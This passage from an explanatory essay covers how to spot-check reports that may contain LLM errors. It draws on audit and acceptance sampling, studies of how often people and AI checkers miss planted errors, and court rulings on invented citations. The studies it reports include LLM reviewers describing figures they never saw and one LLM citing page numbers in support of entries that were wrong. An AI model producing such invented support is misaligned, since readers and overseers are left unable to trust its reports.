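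A sample chosen to look typical can still be unrepresentative. *The Second Controversy*, part of a history of survey sampling on Statistics Canada's website, describes how Gini and Galvani chose 29 of Italy's 214 census districts in 1929 so that their averages on seven important variables closely matched those of the whole country. In 1934 the statistician Jerzy Neyman showed that the 29 districts differed substantially from the country on other important variables. Likewise, 30 claims chosen to match a document's mix of topics and lengths may still misrepresent its errors.

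Some of the randomly chosen claims will be hard to check, perhaps because the source is behind a paywall or out of print. Swapping them for others could remove invented references from the sample, since those can't be found either. The FRC's *ISA (UK and Ireland) 530* (2009), the British and Irish edition of the international standard on audit sampling, requires auditors to count an item as wrong if they can apply neither the planned test nor a suitable alternative. The PCAOB standard is a little more lenient. Auditors can leave the missing items if counting them as wrong would not change the verdict, but should consider looking for other evidence if it would. The PCAOB approach also seems reasonable for a report with 29 true claims and one untraceable source.

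Dividing the claims into groups, or strata, and sampling each one separately can make a check more efficient. Suppose records show that the LLM wrote 60 of the claims and gets 5% wrong, while a person wrote 140 and gets 1% wrong. A random sample of 30 would contain about nine of the LLM's claims and an average of 0.66 errors. A sample of 30 drawn only from the LLM's claims would contain an average of 1.5. It also makes sense to group claims by kind, such as references, figures and summaries of sources, because LLMs' error rates differ so much between them.

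According to the FRC edition, results from one group "can only be projected to the items that make up that stratum", so thirty sound references are poor evidence that the figures are right. Splitting the 30 checks equally between three kinds of claim gives evidence about each, but if all ten checks in a group find no errors, around a quarter of its claims could still be wrong. A reader can pool results across groups only to the extent that their errors share a cause, such as an author who checked nothing.

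Auditors often choose items in proportion to their value, a method called *monetary-unit sampling*. They sample individual dollars from the accounts, then examine the invoice or balance that contains each chosen dollar. This makes a $10,000 balance 100 times as likely to be chosen as a $100 one.

A reader can give each of the 40 essential claims a weight of 4 and each of the 160 background claims a weight of 1, for a total of 320 units. Listing the claims in order, starting at a random unit, and taking every 10.67th unit then selects 30 claims. Each essential claim has a 37.5% chance of selection and each background claim about 9.4%, so the sample should contain about 15 of each. If all 15 essential claims in the sample prove correct, up to five of the other 25 could still be false.

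When there are only 40 essential claims, checking them all is better than weighting. Auditors following the PCAOB standard do this with large items, examining every item for which accepting any sampling risk is unjustified and sampling only from the rest. Weighting is more useful for, say, a program with thousands of important lines.

Checking ten neighbouring claims is quicker than checking ten scattered ones, because neighbouring claims often share a source. But it is more likely to miss every error if the errors are clustered too. Suppose the report has ten sections of 20 claims each, and all ten of its false claims are in one section. A random sample of 30 claims from the whole report has a 19% chance of missing all ten, the same as if they were spread out. A reader who picks three sections at random and checks ten claims in each has a 70% chance of missing all ten, because that is the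 chance of not picking the bad section.

The *design effect*, a term from the survey statistician Leslie Kish, measures this loss. If the reader checks *m* claims per section, and ρ is the correlation between errors in the same section, the design effect is roughly

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

In this example the correlation ρ is about 0.45, so the design effect is about 5 and the 30 checks give as much information as about six independent ones. If ρ were 0.1, as it is for neighbouring statements in GPT-4o's biographies, they would give as much as about 16.

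No sample of the report's claims can reveal what the report leaves out. Auditors have the same difficulty with unpaid bills that a company never recorded. The PCAOB standard recommends sampling from a source in which the missing items would appear, such as later payments or shipping documents. The reader of the streetlight argument could likewise pick a few random documents from the town's project file and check whether the report deals with each one. That sample could include the engineer's memo about the poles.

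### Fixing the rule before the check

A reader who starts checking without a plan can be tempted to explain away the first error and keep sampling until the results look better. Reporting only the last sample would then be badly misleading. Suppose 20 of the document's 200 claims are false. A single random sample of 30 has only a 3% chance of containing no false claims, but a reader who discards each bad sample and draws a new one has about a 15% chance of getting a clean one within five attempts.

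Factories use *acceptance sampling* to decide whether to accept a batch after testing only part of it. NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, a page in the US standards agency's engineering handbook, credits Harold Dodge and Harry Romig with popularising the method, which the US military first applied to bullets in the Second World War. Testing a bullet destroys it, so the military couldn't test them all, but shipping them untested would have risked failures in battle. An acceptance plan sets the sample size *n* and the maximum number of defects *c* allowed in the sample for the batch to pass.

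*Attribute Sampling Plans*, a chapter of an online textbook, explains how to choose the two numbers. The *producer's risk*, by convention 5%, is the chance of rejecting a batch of acceptable quality. The *customer's risk*, by convention 10%, is the chance of accepting a batch of unacceptable quality. The three possible plans below for the report use the exact formula for a batch of 200 claims and treat two false claims as acceptable and 30 as unacceptable.

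| Plan | Chance of rejecting a report with 2 false claims | Chance of accepting a report with 30 false claims |
|---|---|---|
| Check 30, allow none false | 28% | 0.5% |
| Check 30, allow one false | 2% | 4% |
| Check 24, allow one false | 1% | 9% |

A rule that rejects a report for a single false claim throws out more than a quarter of the careful reports. Allowing one error in 30 checks keeps both risks below the conventional limits, as does allowing one in 24. A reader who considers an invented source far worse than an ordinary slip may want a separate rule for it.

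The verdict applies only to the two quality levels in the table. A report with ten false claims falls between them, and the second plan would pass it a little more than half the time. A pass is also very weak evidence about the essential claims, which is a reason to use such plans for the background and check the essential claims separately.

Some plans save effort by sampling in stages. *Attribute Sampling Plans* compares two plans for a batch of 1,000. Under the single-sample plan, the inspector examines 134 items and accepts the batch if at most three are defective. Under the double plan, the inspector first examines 88 items, accepts the batch if at most one is defective, and rejects it if four or more are. If two or three are defective, the inspector examines another 88 and accepts the batch if the two samples contain at most four defects in total. The two plans offer almost the same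 protection, but the double plan requires fewer inspections on average at every level of quality. According to the textbook, double sampling is impractical when each test takes days, but looking up a claim rarely takes that long.

With the two-state model, a reader can also update after every claim and stop once the answer is clear enough. After the first false claim, the chance that nobody checked is 87%. Suppose the reader decides to stop when that chance falls below 5% or rises above 95%. Thirty-two clean checks in a row would bring it below 5%, and another false claim among the next 11 checks would bring it above 95%. If the error came later than that, the reader would have to continue. This rule is safe because every check stays in the calculation, which is not true of redrawing the sample until it is clean.

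An organisation that handles many reports can go further and check every claim in any report that fails, correcting whatever is wrong. Engineers call this *rectifying inspection*. If *A* is the chance that a report passes, the average share of false claims left across all reports is

*A* × *p* × (200 − *n*)/200

Under the plan that checks 30 claims and allows one error, the average error rate left after checking is never higher than about 2.4%. It peaks when about 5% of the claims in incoming reports are false. Reports much worse than that nearly always fail and get a full check, and better ones have few errors to begin with. Checkers look at an average of about 36 claims per report if 1% of the claims are false, and about 192 if 15% are.

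The sample size doesn't have to be exactly right. In one of Hald's models, a sample half or twice the ideal size raised the avoidable costs by no more than about 14%. He thought choosing the correct model mattered more than knowing its parameters precisely. For a report, this suggests that whether the errors are likely to have a common cause matters more than whether to check 25 claims or 35.

### What auditors do when a sample contains an error

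Suppose the reader checks 30 random claims and finds one false. The author corrects it and says it was an isolated slip. Financial auditors often hear this explanation, and their standards call for scepticism about it.

The FRC's ISA 530 requires the auditor to investigate the nature and cause of every error in the sample and consider its effect on the rest of the audit. If several errors have something in common, such as a location or a time of year, the auditor may examine every item with that feature. For a report, this could mean checking every claim that cites the same source as the errors, or that the LLM wrote in the same session.

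The auditor must then *project* the errors, which means estimating the total error in the whole population. The PCAOB gives the example of an auditor who examines every twentieth item in a list of 1,000 and finds overstatements of $3,000. Since the sample is a twentieth of the list, the projected overstatement is $60,000. In the same way, if a reader checks 30 of 200 claims and finds one false, the projected total is about 6.7 false claims. Correcting that one leaves about 5.7.

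An auditor then compares the projection with the *tolerable misstatement*, the largest error that the accounts could contain without misleading anyone, and leaves a margin for bad luck in the sample. If the tolerable misstatement for a $1 million account is $50,000, a projection of $10,000 is reassuring and one close to $50,000 is not. In a report, no false essential claim is acceptable, but the reader has to decide how much error to accept in the background claims. One error in a sample of 30 is compatible with a true error rate of nearly 15%, by the same convention as before.

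The standards do allow for a one-off error, which they call an *anomaly*. IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 530* (2022) defines it as an error that is "demonstrably not representative" of errors in the population. According to the FRC edition, anomalies are extremely rare, and the auditor must do additional work to establish with a high degree of certainty that the rest of the population is unaffected. The auditor may then leave the anomaly out of the projection but must still count the error itself.

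An author could sometimes meet this test. Jessica's friend, whose LLM added a nonexistent paper while reformatting a reference list, still had the original list. Comparing the two versions line by line would show whether the LLM had changed anything else. If it found no other changes, the comparison would be much stronger evidence that the other references were sound than an explanation of how the mistake happened.

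An AI tool converted the FRC's web page for ISA 530 from a PDF, and the page carries a warning at the top that no human has verified the result. The Australian standard-setter, AUASB, publishes the paragraph on anomalies with the same wording, so a reader can trust that passage. But this is only one check of the conversion, and the passage wasn't chosen at random.

Fraud calls for a stronger reaction than error. The PCAOB's older *AU Section 312* treated an isolated, immaterial error in processing data as generally insignificant to the audit, but required an auditor who detected fraud to consider the integrity of the people involved and the effect on other parts of the audit. The FRC's *ISA (UK and Ireland) 240*, in an edition that applied until 2016, gives the reason. Fraud involves an incentive or pressure, an opportunity, or some way of rationalising the act, so one instance is "unlikely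 to be an isolated occurrence".

*International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025), issued by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, separates fraud from error by intention. It applies to accounts for periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026. When auditors find a misstatement due to fraud, they have to reconsider the reliability of what managers have told them and of the evidence they have already gathered. A sample they had already checked and found clean may therefore lose some of its value as evidence.

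Most invented references involve no fraud in this sense. But the auditors' reasoning depends on the cause being persistent, and a cause can persist without intent. If an author pasted in an LLM's output without reading it, that probably affected more than one sentence. So a reader can follow the auditors and treat an invented source as evidence of problems in much of the document, without deciding whether the author was dishonest.

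LLM errors are in one respect easier to sample than fraud. The IAASB warns that methods that work well for finding errors may not work for fraud, because people who know what auditors usually check can hide false entries elsewhere. It therefore tells auditors to make their choice of tests partly unpredictable. An LLM's mistakes may be plausible, but ordinarily nobody has hidden them from the checker. This advantage disappears if the author knows which claims the reader will check and corrects only those. The reader can prevent this by picking claims at random after receiving the final version.

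### Sampling what software has cleared

Readers increasingly use software to find suspect claims first. Suppose a program flags 40 of a document's 200 claims, and the author checks those and corrects the false ones. The number of errors among the 40 is a poor guide to the number among the 160 unchecked claims, because the program chose the 40 for being suspicious.

Lawyers use an *elusion test* to check documents that nobody has reviewed. In a large lawsuit, each side may have to hand over every relevant document from a collection of hundreds of thousands. Software ranks the documents by likely relevance, people review the ones near the top, and the rest go into a discard pile. Reviewers then read a random sample of the pile to estimate the *elusion rate*, the share of all discarded documents that are relevant.

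Suppose the discard pile has 100,000 documents, and reviewers find three relevant ones in a random sample of 1,500. The elusion rate is 0.2%, which projects to about 200 missed documents. Whether that is a good result depends on how many relevant documents the search found. If it found 2,000, it caught about 91% of all the relevant documents. If it found only 300, it caught about 60%. Lawyers call this share *recall*, and it can be poor despite a low elusion rate when relevant documents are rare.

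The single figure is also uncertain because it comes from a sample. By the usual 5% convention, three hits in 1,500 are compatible with as many as about 517 missed documents, so recall could be as low as 79% in the first case and 37% in the second.

For the 200-claim report, the equivalent is a random check of the 160 claims that the program passed. If 30 of them all turn out to be true, up to 13 of the other 130 could still be false. That is slightly better than the 17 that could remain after a clean sample of the whole report, and the author has also corrected the errors that the program found. If the sample does contain an error, the reader should find out why the program missed it. For example, a reference checker that confirms only that cited papers exist will miss every claim that cites a real paper that doesn't support it, so the reader would need to check cited claims by hand.

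## How often checkers miss errors, and how readers react to AI use

The calculations so far apply to checkers who notice every false claim they examine, but real checkers miss some. *Sensitivity* is the probability that a checker who examines a false claim notices that it is false. Researchers usually measure it by planting a known number of errors in a document.

### What people miss

In one of the larger tests of how well reviewers catch errors, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008, *What errors do peer reviewers detect*) sent 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal, three papers with nine major errors planted in each. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or about 30% of the planted errors. Short training courses barely improved detection.

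Reviewers who wanted to reject a paper had found more of its errors than those who didn't. Over 60% of them noticed that the trial had assigned patients to treatments in a biased way, compared with under 40% of the others. A referee has to judge a whole study, while someone doing a spot check only compares one claim with its source, so most spot checks probably catch more than 30% of errors.

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) measured how often programmers fixed defects in AI-written code. Thirty-six programmers, mostly of intermediate skill, each used an AI agent to write six short Python functions. In two of the six, the agent's code had a defect but passed the automatic tests supplied with the task. The instructions had warned that these tests covered only basic functionality. Participants fixed 28 of these 71 defects, or 39%. Beginners fixed 17% and advanced programmers 57%, and the rate for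 individual tasks ranged from 8% to 75%.

In 34 of the 43 cases where participants missed the defect, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent was a better indicator of whether they had caught it. They spent about 11 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 6 on those where they missed it, though some of the extra time presumably went on the repair. An author's statement that they are sure the report is right is therefore weak evidence, and a record of which sources they opened would be more useful.

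A citation can make a false claim harder to catch. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions, first alone and then with an AI system's answer and its sources. The system raised overall accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%, but it sometimes gave a wrong answer to a physician who had started with the right one. In those cases, physicians who thought none of the citations supported the AI's answer kept their own 23 times out of 25, while those who thought at least one citation supported it kept their own only 8 times out of 23.

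These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign supportive citations at random, so the second group of questions may have been harder. But the result fits Hosseini's worry that inaccurate citations of real works are harder to detect than invented ones.

Seeing the AI's answer first can also make a checker less accurate. A review of AI in clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell from 82% to 46%, and that of inexperienced ones from 80% to 20%. Someone checking a figure in the 200-claim report should probably look it up before rereading the report's figure.

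Human review sometimes works very well. According to *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, human checking cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. If the reviewers added no errors of their own, they removed nearly nine in ten. A clinician who took part in the conversation presumably knows what the note should contain and so has a large advantage over a reader who has only the report.

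The same review warns that omissions are especially hard to spot. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, makes this point about legal drafting, where a lawyer can find a missing precedent only by redoing the research. Williams also found that existing studies of legal AI measure how often the tools fail, not how often reviewers catch the failures, even though New York's court rules depend on careful human review.

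### What AI checkers miss

AI checkers range from nearly useless to about as good as a specialist. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) worked with Claude to plant 100 errors in ten psychology papers, then gave the papers to various AI models and two commercial review tools. The best, GPT-5.5, caught 71 errors, and the worst, a tool called Reviewer3, caught 30. Litvak ran the tests between March and June 2026, so newer models may do better.

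Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, got much worse results from two older models, Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral-Large. When asked for an ordinary review, they caught 12.1% of 145 errors planted in computer science papers. Telling them to compare numbers in the abstract with the tables, and claims about figures with the figures, raised this to 22.2%. About half of the reviews written without access to a paper's figures described the figures anyway, so the checkers also introduced invented claims.

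At the other extreme, *Error Detection and Correction in Chinese Radiology Reports Using Large Language Models* found that DeepSeek-R1 matched the radiologists, catching between 83% and 94% of errors depending on the set of reports. The researchers had given the model detailed instructions for this one type of document.

*Expediting data extraction using a large language model* (2025) is the closest test of comparing a report with its sources. In it, an LLM checked facts that people had extracted from publications for a research review. The researchers had altered ten publication dates, and the LLM noticed one. They had also put wrong information into 40 cells by swapping entries between columns and between rows, and it noticed none. It even gave page numbers as evidence that the swapped entries were right, so a checker's page reference is weak evidence until someone opens the page.

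Using several AI checkers helps, up to a point. Together, all the systems in Litvak's test caught 93 of the 100 errors, but running the same model three times found nothing new. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. In one, Litvak had deleted a paper's statement that its authors reported all their measures and exclusions.

The results also show how far the systems' misses overlapped. If the eleven systems had missed errors independently, the chance that all of them would miss a given error would be the product of their miss rates, or about 0.00015. The expected number of errors missed by all would then be about 0.02, not seven. Three independent checkers with the miss rates of GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro would have been enough to get down to seven in 100:

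0.29 × 0.40 × 0.58 ≈ 0.07

So eleven AI systems did about as well as three independent ones. Some of the eleven were the same model with different settings, which explains part of the overlap.

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) looked for shared blind spots in code review. Claude found all five textbook bugs, such as a mistake in the leap-year rule, every time. Four models from three families were also tested on five bugs that a reviewer could recognise only by knowing what the program was for. Their detection rates ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the bug and the family. Five bugs are too few to measure how strongly the families' misses are related, but the results suggest that success on textbook errors is a poor guide to success on other errors.

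None of these experiments directly tested whether a model misses its own mistakes. Alharbi's came closest, because Pixtral-Large had proposed the planted errors. As a reviewer working from text alone, Pixtral-Large caught 18% of them, while Qwen2.5-VL caught 11%. This is weak evidence that models can detect their own errors, because Pixtral-Large had made these on request. A model from another company may have learned the same wrong date from its training data, so having the checker consult the source matters more than switching models.

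AI checkers also reject sound work. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) analysed 4,551 judgments by LLMs on compliance tasks. When correct work came with an elaborate record of how it had been done, some of the LLMs became more likely to reject it, and did so confidently. In Litvak, GPT-5.5 made 512 comments and caught 71 errors, but Litvak did not measure false alarms, so we don't know how many of the other comments were justified.

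False alarms make a program's flag weaker evidence of an unchecked report than a confirmed error is. In the two-state model, a confirmed false claim is 15 times as likely to appear in an unchecked report as in a checked one. Suppose a program catches 60% of false claims but also flags 5% of true ones. It then flags about 13% of claims in an unchecked report and 5.6% in a checked one, so a flag is only about 2.4 times as likely in the unchecked report. One flag raises the probability that nobody checked the report from 30% to 51%, whereas a confirmed error raises it to 87%.

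### Correcting a spot check for missed errors

Suppose a checker with sensitivity *s* examines *n* random claims from a long document in which a share *p* is false, and never mistakes a true claim for a false one. The chance of finding no errors is

(1 − *sp*)^*n*

The rule of three, which gave an upper bound of 10% after 30 clean checks, therefore applies to *sp*. To get a bound on *p*, the reader has to divide by the sensitivity:

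*p* ≤ 3/(*ns*)

With 60% sensitivity, 30 apparently clean checks support a bound of about 17%.

Recovery after a discovered error is slower too. At 60% sensitivity, a random claim from an unchecked report passes 91% of the time, because the checker notices only 9 of every 15 false claims. A claim from a checked report passes 99.4% of the time. Each apparently clean check therefore multiplies the odds that nobody checked by 0.91/0.994, or about 0.92 instead of 0.86. After 30 such checks, the chance that nobody checked the report is still 31%, so the expected error rate among the remaining claims is

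0.31 × 15% + 0.69 × 1% ≈ 5.4%

A perfect checker would have reduced it to 1.9%. The table shows the same calculation for other sensitivities, assuming all 30 checks are of background claims.

| Sensitivity | Roughly comparable checker | Upper bound on error rate | Expected error rate after the discovered error | Whole-document trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | 10% | 1.9% | 63% |
| 90% | DeepSeek-R1 on radiology reports | 11% | 2.4% | 60% |
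| 60% | Advanced programmers on AI-written code | 17% | 5.4% | 46% |
| 30% | Referees of medical papers | 33% | 9.9% | 24% |
| 12% | Two older LLMs asked for an ordinary review | 83% | 12.1% | 14% |

If a checker catches 60% of errors, about 50 checks that find nothing wrong are as informative as 30 from a checker who catches every error. At 12%, it would take 250 checks, which is more than the number of claims in the report.

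Missed errors also lower trust in the claims that passed. If a checker who catches 60% of errors examines all 40 essential claims after the discovered error and finds nothing wrong, the chance that all 40 are true is about 73%. If a second checker catches errors at the same rate, misses them independently of the first, and also finds nothing, the chance rises to 91%. Checking the essential claims a second time is a better use of time than checking more background claims, which leaves trust in the whole document at 67% at best.

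### Estimating a checker's sensitivity

An editor can measure a checker's sensitivity by planting errors. Before handing over the report, the editor changes 20 claims known to be true and keeps a list of the changes, partly to undo them afterwards. If the checker finds 12, the estimated sensitivity is 60%. With only 20 planted errors, that estimate is rough, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 36% to 81%. Depending on where in that range the true sensitivity lies, the upper bound on the error rate after 30 apparently clean checks could be anywhere from 12% to 28%.

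The estimate can also correct a count of real errors. If the checker finds nine errors that nobody planted, the report probably had about 15 (9/0.6). Litvak suggests doing this separately for each kind of error. If checkers catch a tenth of some kind, the reader multiplies that count by ten. Litvak points out that this fails for any kind that no checker catches, because the count is zero.

Planted errors have to resemble real ones, which is difficult to achieve. AI models found Litvak's first set too easily, and making subtler errors required deleting text as well as altering it. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) had an LLM write contradictions into papers, and human raters judged that 34% of a sample of 50 did not fit well with the surrounding sentences. The poor fit should have made the contradictions easier to find, but AI reviewers still did poorly. A checker's score on crudely planted errors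 is therefore probably higher than its score on real ones would be. Scores on Litvak's deletions could be too low if the deletions are subtler than most real errors.

*Capture-recapture* needs no planted errors. Ecologists use it to count fish: they catch some, mark them and put them back, then see what share of a second catch has marks. For a report, two checkers examine the same claims without comparing notes. The first finds *n*1 false claims, the second finds *n*2, and *m* are on both lists. The second checker has found *m* of the first checker's *n*1 errors, so *m*/*n*1 is an estimate of the second checker's sensitivity. Dividing *n*2 by it gives the estimated total number of errors:

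*N* ≈ *n*1 · *n*2 / *m*

Suppose both checkers go through all 200 claims. The first finds 12 false claims and the second finds 10, including 6 that the first also found. The estimated total number of false claims is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. Together the checkers have found 16 different errors, so about 4 are left. Their estimated sensitivities are 60% and 50%.

The method assumes that an error one checker misses is no harder than average for the other to find. Suppose the report also contains ten claims that misrepresent a real paper behind a paywall that neither checker can get past. The three counts stay the same, so the estimate is still 20, although the true total is 30.

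The same bias appears when some errors are merely hard to find. Suppose each checker finds 80% of 15 easy errors and 20% of 15 hard ones. Each checker then finds 15 errors on average, with about ten in common, and the formula estimates a total of about 22. The reader would expect two or three errors to remain when about ten do.

Two runs of the same model are an extreme case of checkers that are alike. If GPT-5.5 found the same 71 of Litvak's errors both times, the estimated total would be 71 × 71 / 71 = 71, which implies that none are left when 29 are. Many shared finds can mean that both checkers are thorough or that they are alike. A person who opens the sources and an LLM that compares the report's numbers with each other would make a better pair, though both might still overlook a missing cost. Planting is more useful for omissions, because the editor can delete a caveat and see whether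 anyone asks for it.

### How readers adjust to AI use

Most readers check nothing and react to whatever they have heard about how a text was written. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, showed news headlines to 4,976 people in the US and UK. In their first experiment, labelling a headline as AI-generated lowered ratings of accuracy and willingness to share by an average of 2.66 percentage points, while labelling it false lowered them by 9.33. The AI label had a similar effect whether the headline was true or false, and whether AI or a human had written it, so it made people more sceptical without helping them tell true from false. Without labels, participants rated ChatGPT's versions of the headlines as more accurate than the originals.

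Readers distinguish light from heavy AI use if someone explains which it was. In the second experiment, some participants learned that a journalist had written the article and AI had only improved its clarity and style. Others learned that AI had written a first draft from the journalist's sources. The label had no significant effect on ratings in either group. It lowered ratings when participants learned that AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article, and lowered them about as much when participants got no explanation. Readers apparently assume AI did everything unless told otherwise, which is unfair to an author who used an LLM only to tidy the prose.

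Ignoring an AI first draft is harder to justify. Some loss of trust would have been reasonable, because a draft can introduce false figures that survive editing, and the explanation did not say whether the journalist had checked the draft.

Disclosing AI use also affects how people see the author. In *The transparency dilemma*, Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann studied disclosure in tasks ranging from communications and analytics to art. Across 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, people consistently placed less trust in those who admitted using AI, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. In an article on the university's website, the researchers add that being found out later seems to reduce trust even more. They do not know whether the loss of trust from disclosure will shrink as AI use becomes normal.

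This penalty is partly misdirected. Many authors who don't disclose LLM use have also used one, so readers should compare an author who discloses it with a typical author who doesn't, rather than with one who certainly wrote every word. An author who says which 60 of the 200 claims came from an LLM has also told readers where to check. If readers trust that author less than one who discloses nothing, authors have a reason to withhold the information that makes a spot check efficient.

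Labels sometimes have no effect. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a survey experiment in which more than 1,500 Americans read messages about public policies. The messages moved their views by almost 10 percentage points on average, whether the label named an AI or a human expert as the writer, and most participants believed the label. Ignoring the label may be sensible when readers can judge an argument for themselves, but it is less sensible when the message contains facts they have to take on trust.

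In the two-state model, learning that nobody checked the report lowers trust in each claim from about 95% to 85%. The AI label's effect of under three points looks small by comparison, although those points are on a rating scale and don't measure probability. Trust in text that a person has carefully checked may need almost no reduction. Readers who see only an AI label therefore seem to react too little when the text is unchecked and too much when it has been checked.

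Seeing a machine fail makes people more careful, but perhaps not for long. In *Looks Fine to Me*, some of the agent's other code visibly failed the supplied tests. When a task with a silent defect came immediately after such a failure, participants fixed the defect in 12 of 24 cases. When one task with correct code came in between, they fixed it in one of 11. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. Still, the pattern resembles Gell-Mann amnesia, and a single good result is too little evidence to justify being less careful.

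Warnings and incentives help somewhat. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes an experiment at Boston University in which researchers warned students that ChatGPT often summarises academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex mathematics. The students then checked its summaries more often, but not its mathematics. Some said they already trusted AI with mathematics, and some blamed the time limit. In another experiment, at the Wharton School, immediate feedback and cash rewards for right answers made people defer less to faulty AI, but did not stop them. Even being caught in an error may not make people check. The article also reports that a lawyer in Alabama, told that one of his filings cited an invented case, promised that it would not happen again and then cited more nonexistent cases in the next sentence.

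## How courts treat evidence that is partly false

Courts have an old maxim about witnesses who lie, *falsus in uno, falsus in omnibus*, or "false in one thing, false in everything". Historians have traced it to English treason trials of the late seventeenth century, though it is probably older. Juries at that time had to presume that a witness who lied about one matter was unreliable about all the others. Applied to a document, this strict form of the maxim would mean presuming the whole document unreliable because of one lie.

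By the early nineteenth century, English judges were telling juries that they could apply the maxim *falsus in uno, falsus in omnibus* ("false in one thing, false in everything") but did not have to. Lord Ellenborough refused to make it automatic in 1809, reasoning that someone who has sworn falsely about one fact may still feel bound by an oath later. The US Supreme Court was stricter in 1822. In *The Santissima Trinidad*, Justice Joseph Story wrote that courts were bound to apply the maxim when a witness said something false about a matter on which an honest mistake was hardly possible, such as the witness's country of birth.

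Most courts that still use the maxim allow, but do not require, jurors to disregard the rest of a witness's testimony if the witness wilfully lied about a fact that matters to the case. Judge Lance Ito gave jurors such an instruction at O. J. Simpson's murder trial in 1995. California's standard wording at the time let jurors reject everything such a witness had said unless the evidence as a whole showed that the rest was probably true.

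John Henry Wigmore, the leading American writer on evidence in the early twentieth century, called it "in itself worthless" to tell juries that a witness who is "false in one thing" is "false in everything". He argued that the maxim is obvious if it means only that a lie is a reason for caution, and false if it means that a person who lies once lies about everything. He also considered it useless as an instruction, because jurors can already disbelieve any witness. He thought it did harm as well, because lawyers used misunderstandings of it to win new trials over unimportant points.

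In *Kadia v. Gonzales*, a 2007 asylum case, Judge Richard Posner called the maxim a discredited doctrine based on "primitive psychology". He wrote that witnesses constantly misspeak and exaggerate, and that few trials would ever reach a judgment if each slip discredited a witness completely. But he accepted that some slips show that a witness is a liar, and that these count even when they are unrelated to the core of the testimony. The likelihood ratios for typing slips and leftover chatbot remarks follow the same principle.

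The maxim has survived best in immigration cases. In *Enying Li v. Holder* (2013), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, allowed judges who find an applicant not credible on one claim to count that finding against the applicant's other claims. The Second Circuit, in New York, stated a more careful version in *Siewe v. Gonzales* (2007). A fraudulent document counts against all evidence that depends at all on the applicant's credibility, but not against a record that someone else produced and that a court can confirm with its source. This is close to the dependency rule in the streetlight example, with the applicant's honesty as the shared factor.

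### A rule about liars, and authors who did not check

The maxim applies only to wilful lies, so it does not cover most fabricated references. An LLM is not under oath, and an author who pastes in its output may sincerely believe it.

The requirement of a wilful lie makes sense because a lie casts much more doubt on the essential claims than a careless error does. Suppose ten of the report's 200 claims are false. A dishonest author would put the false claims where they help most, so all ten might be among the 40 essential claims. A reader who finds one of them should then expect nine of the other 39 essential claims to be false, or 23%. If the author was careless and the errors are spread evenly, the figure is nine in 199, or about 4.5%.

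Courts have mostly avoided the problem of intent by focusing on the person who signs. The Ninth Circuit's *LNU v. Blanche* (2026) concerned two immigration lawyers whose briefs cited nonexistent cases. The judges held that a lawyer breaks the rules "at the point of signing and filing", not while researching or drafting. By signing, a lawyer attests to having reviewed the document and takes responsibility for its accuracy, so it makes no difference whether an LLM or the lawyer invented a case.

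On this view, a signed brief that cites an invented case contains a second false statement, that the signer read the case. Story's old test fits this statement rather well, because nobody can be honestly mistaken about having read something that does not exist. But the false statement shows only that the signer skipped that citation. The two-state model is meant to estimate how many others the signer skipped.

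### Two invented articles in a sworn statement

The best-known ruling on an expert's fabricated references came in *Kohls v. Ellison*, a challenge to a Minnesota law against using deepfakes to influence elections. The state's attorney general submitted sworn declarations from Jevin West of the University of Washington and Jeff Hancock of Stanford, both giving background on AI and deepfakes. Hancock had used GPT-4o while drafting, and his declaration cited two articles that do not exist and named the wrong authors for a third. On 10 January 2025, Judge Laura Provinzino of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota excluded his whole declaration.

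The judge accepted almost everything Hancock said in his defence. She believed that the mistake was innocent, found his explanation plausible, did not dispute his expertise, and allowed that the propositions might be accurate even where the sources were fake. But Hancock normally uses software to check the references in his academic articles, and he had not done so for a statement made under penalty of perjury. She wrote that citing fake sources "shatters his credibility with this Court".

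To estimate how far trust should have fallen on the evidence alone, we can suppose that an expert of Hancock's standing wrote the 200-claim report and that a reader was 95% sure beforehand that he had checked it. Under the guesses used earlier, an invented source is 20 times as likely in an unchecked report as in a checked one, so finding one lowers the chance that he checked to about 49%. The two invented articles had the same cause, so they count roughly as one discovery. About 8% of the remaining claims would then be false, and trust in the whole document would be around 33%. Provinzino therefore had good reason not to rely on the declaration as it stood, although most of its statements were probably true.

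That reasoning does not explain why Provinzino also refused a corrected version. The attorney general offered an amended declaration, and Hancock stood by all his substantive points. Replacing the fake sources with real ones that supported those points would have answered most of the objection about reliability. Provinzino denied the request as moot because she had decided not to consider his testimony at all. She also justified severity on the grounds that fake sources waste the time of the court and the other side, and that lawyers who cite them face steep consequences, so an expert under oath should too. These are reasons to deter other experts, but they have no bearing on whether Hancock was right about deepfakes.

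The challengers' own brief was also flawed. To show that West had contradicted himself, they quoted a line against regulating misinformation from his book but left out a passage in the same paragraph that pointed the other way. Provinzino rejected that argument and considered the rest of their brief as usual. Judges expect lawyers to argue one side, and anyone can check a quotation against the book. An expert's statement depends more on the expert's word, so a loss of credibility does the most damage there.

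### The Washington case

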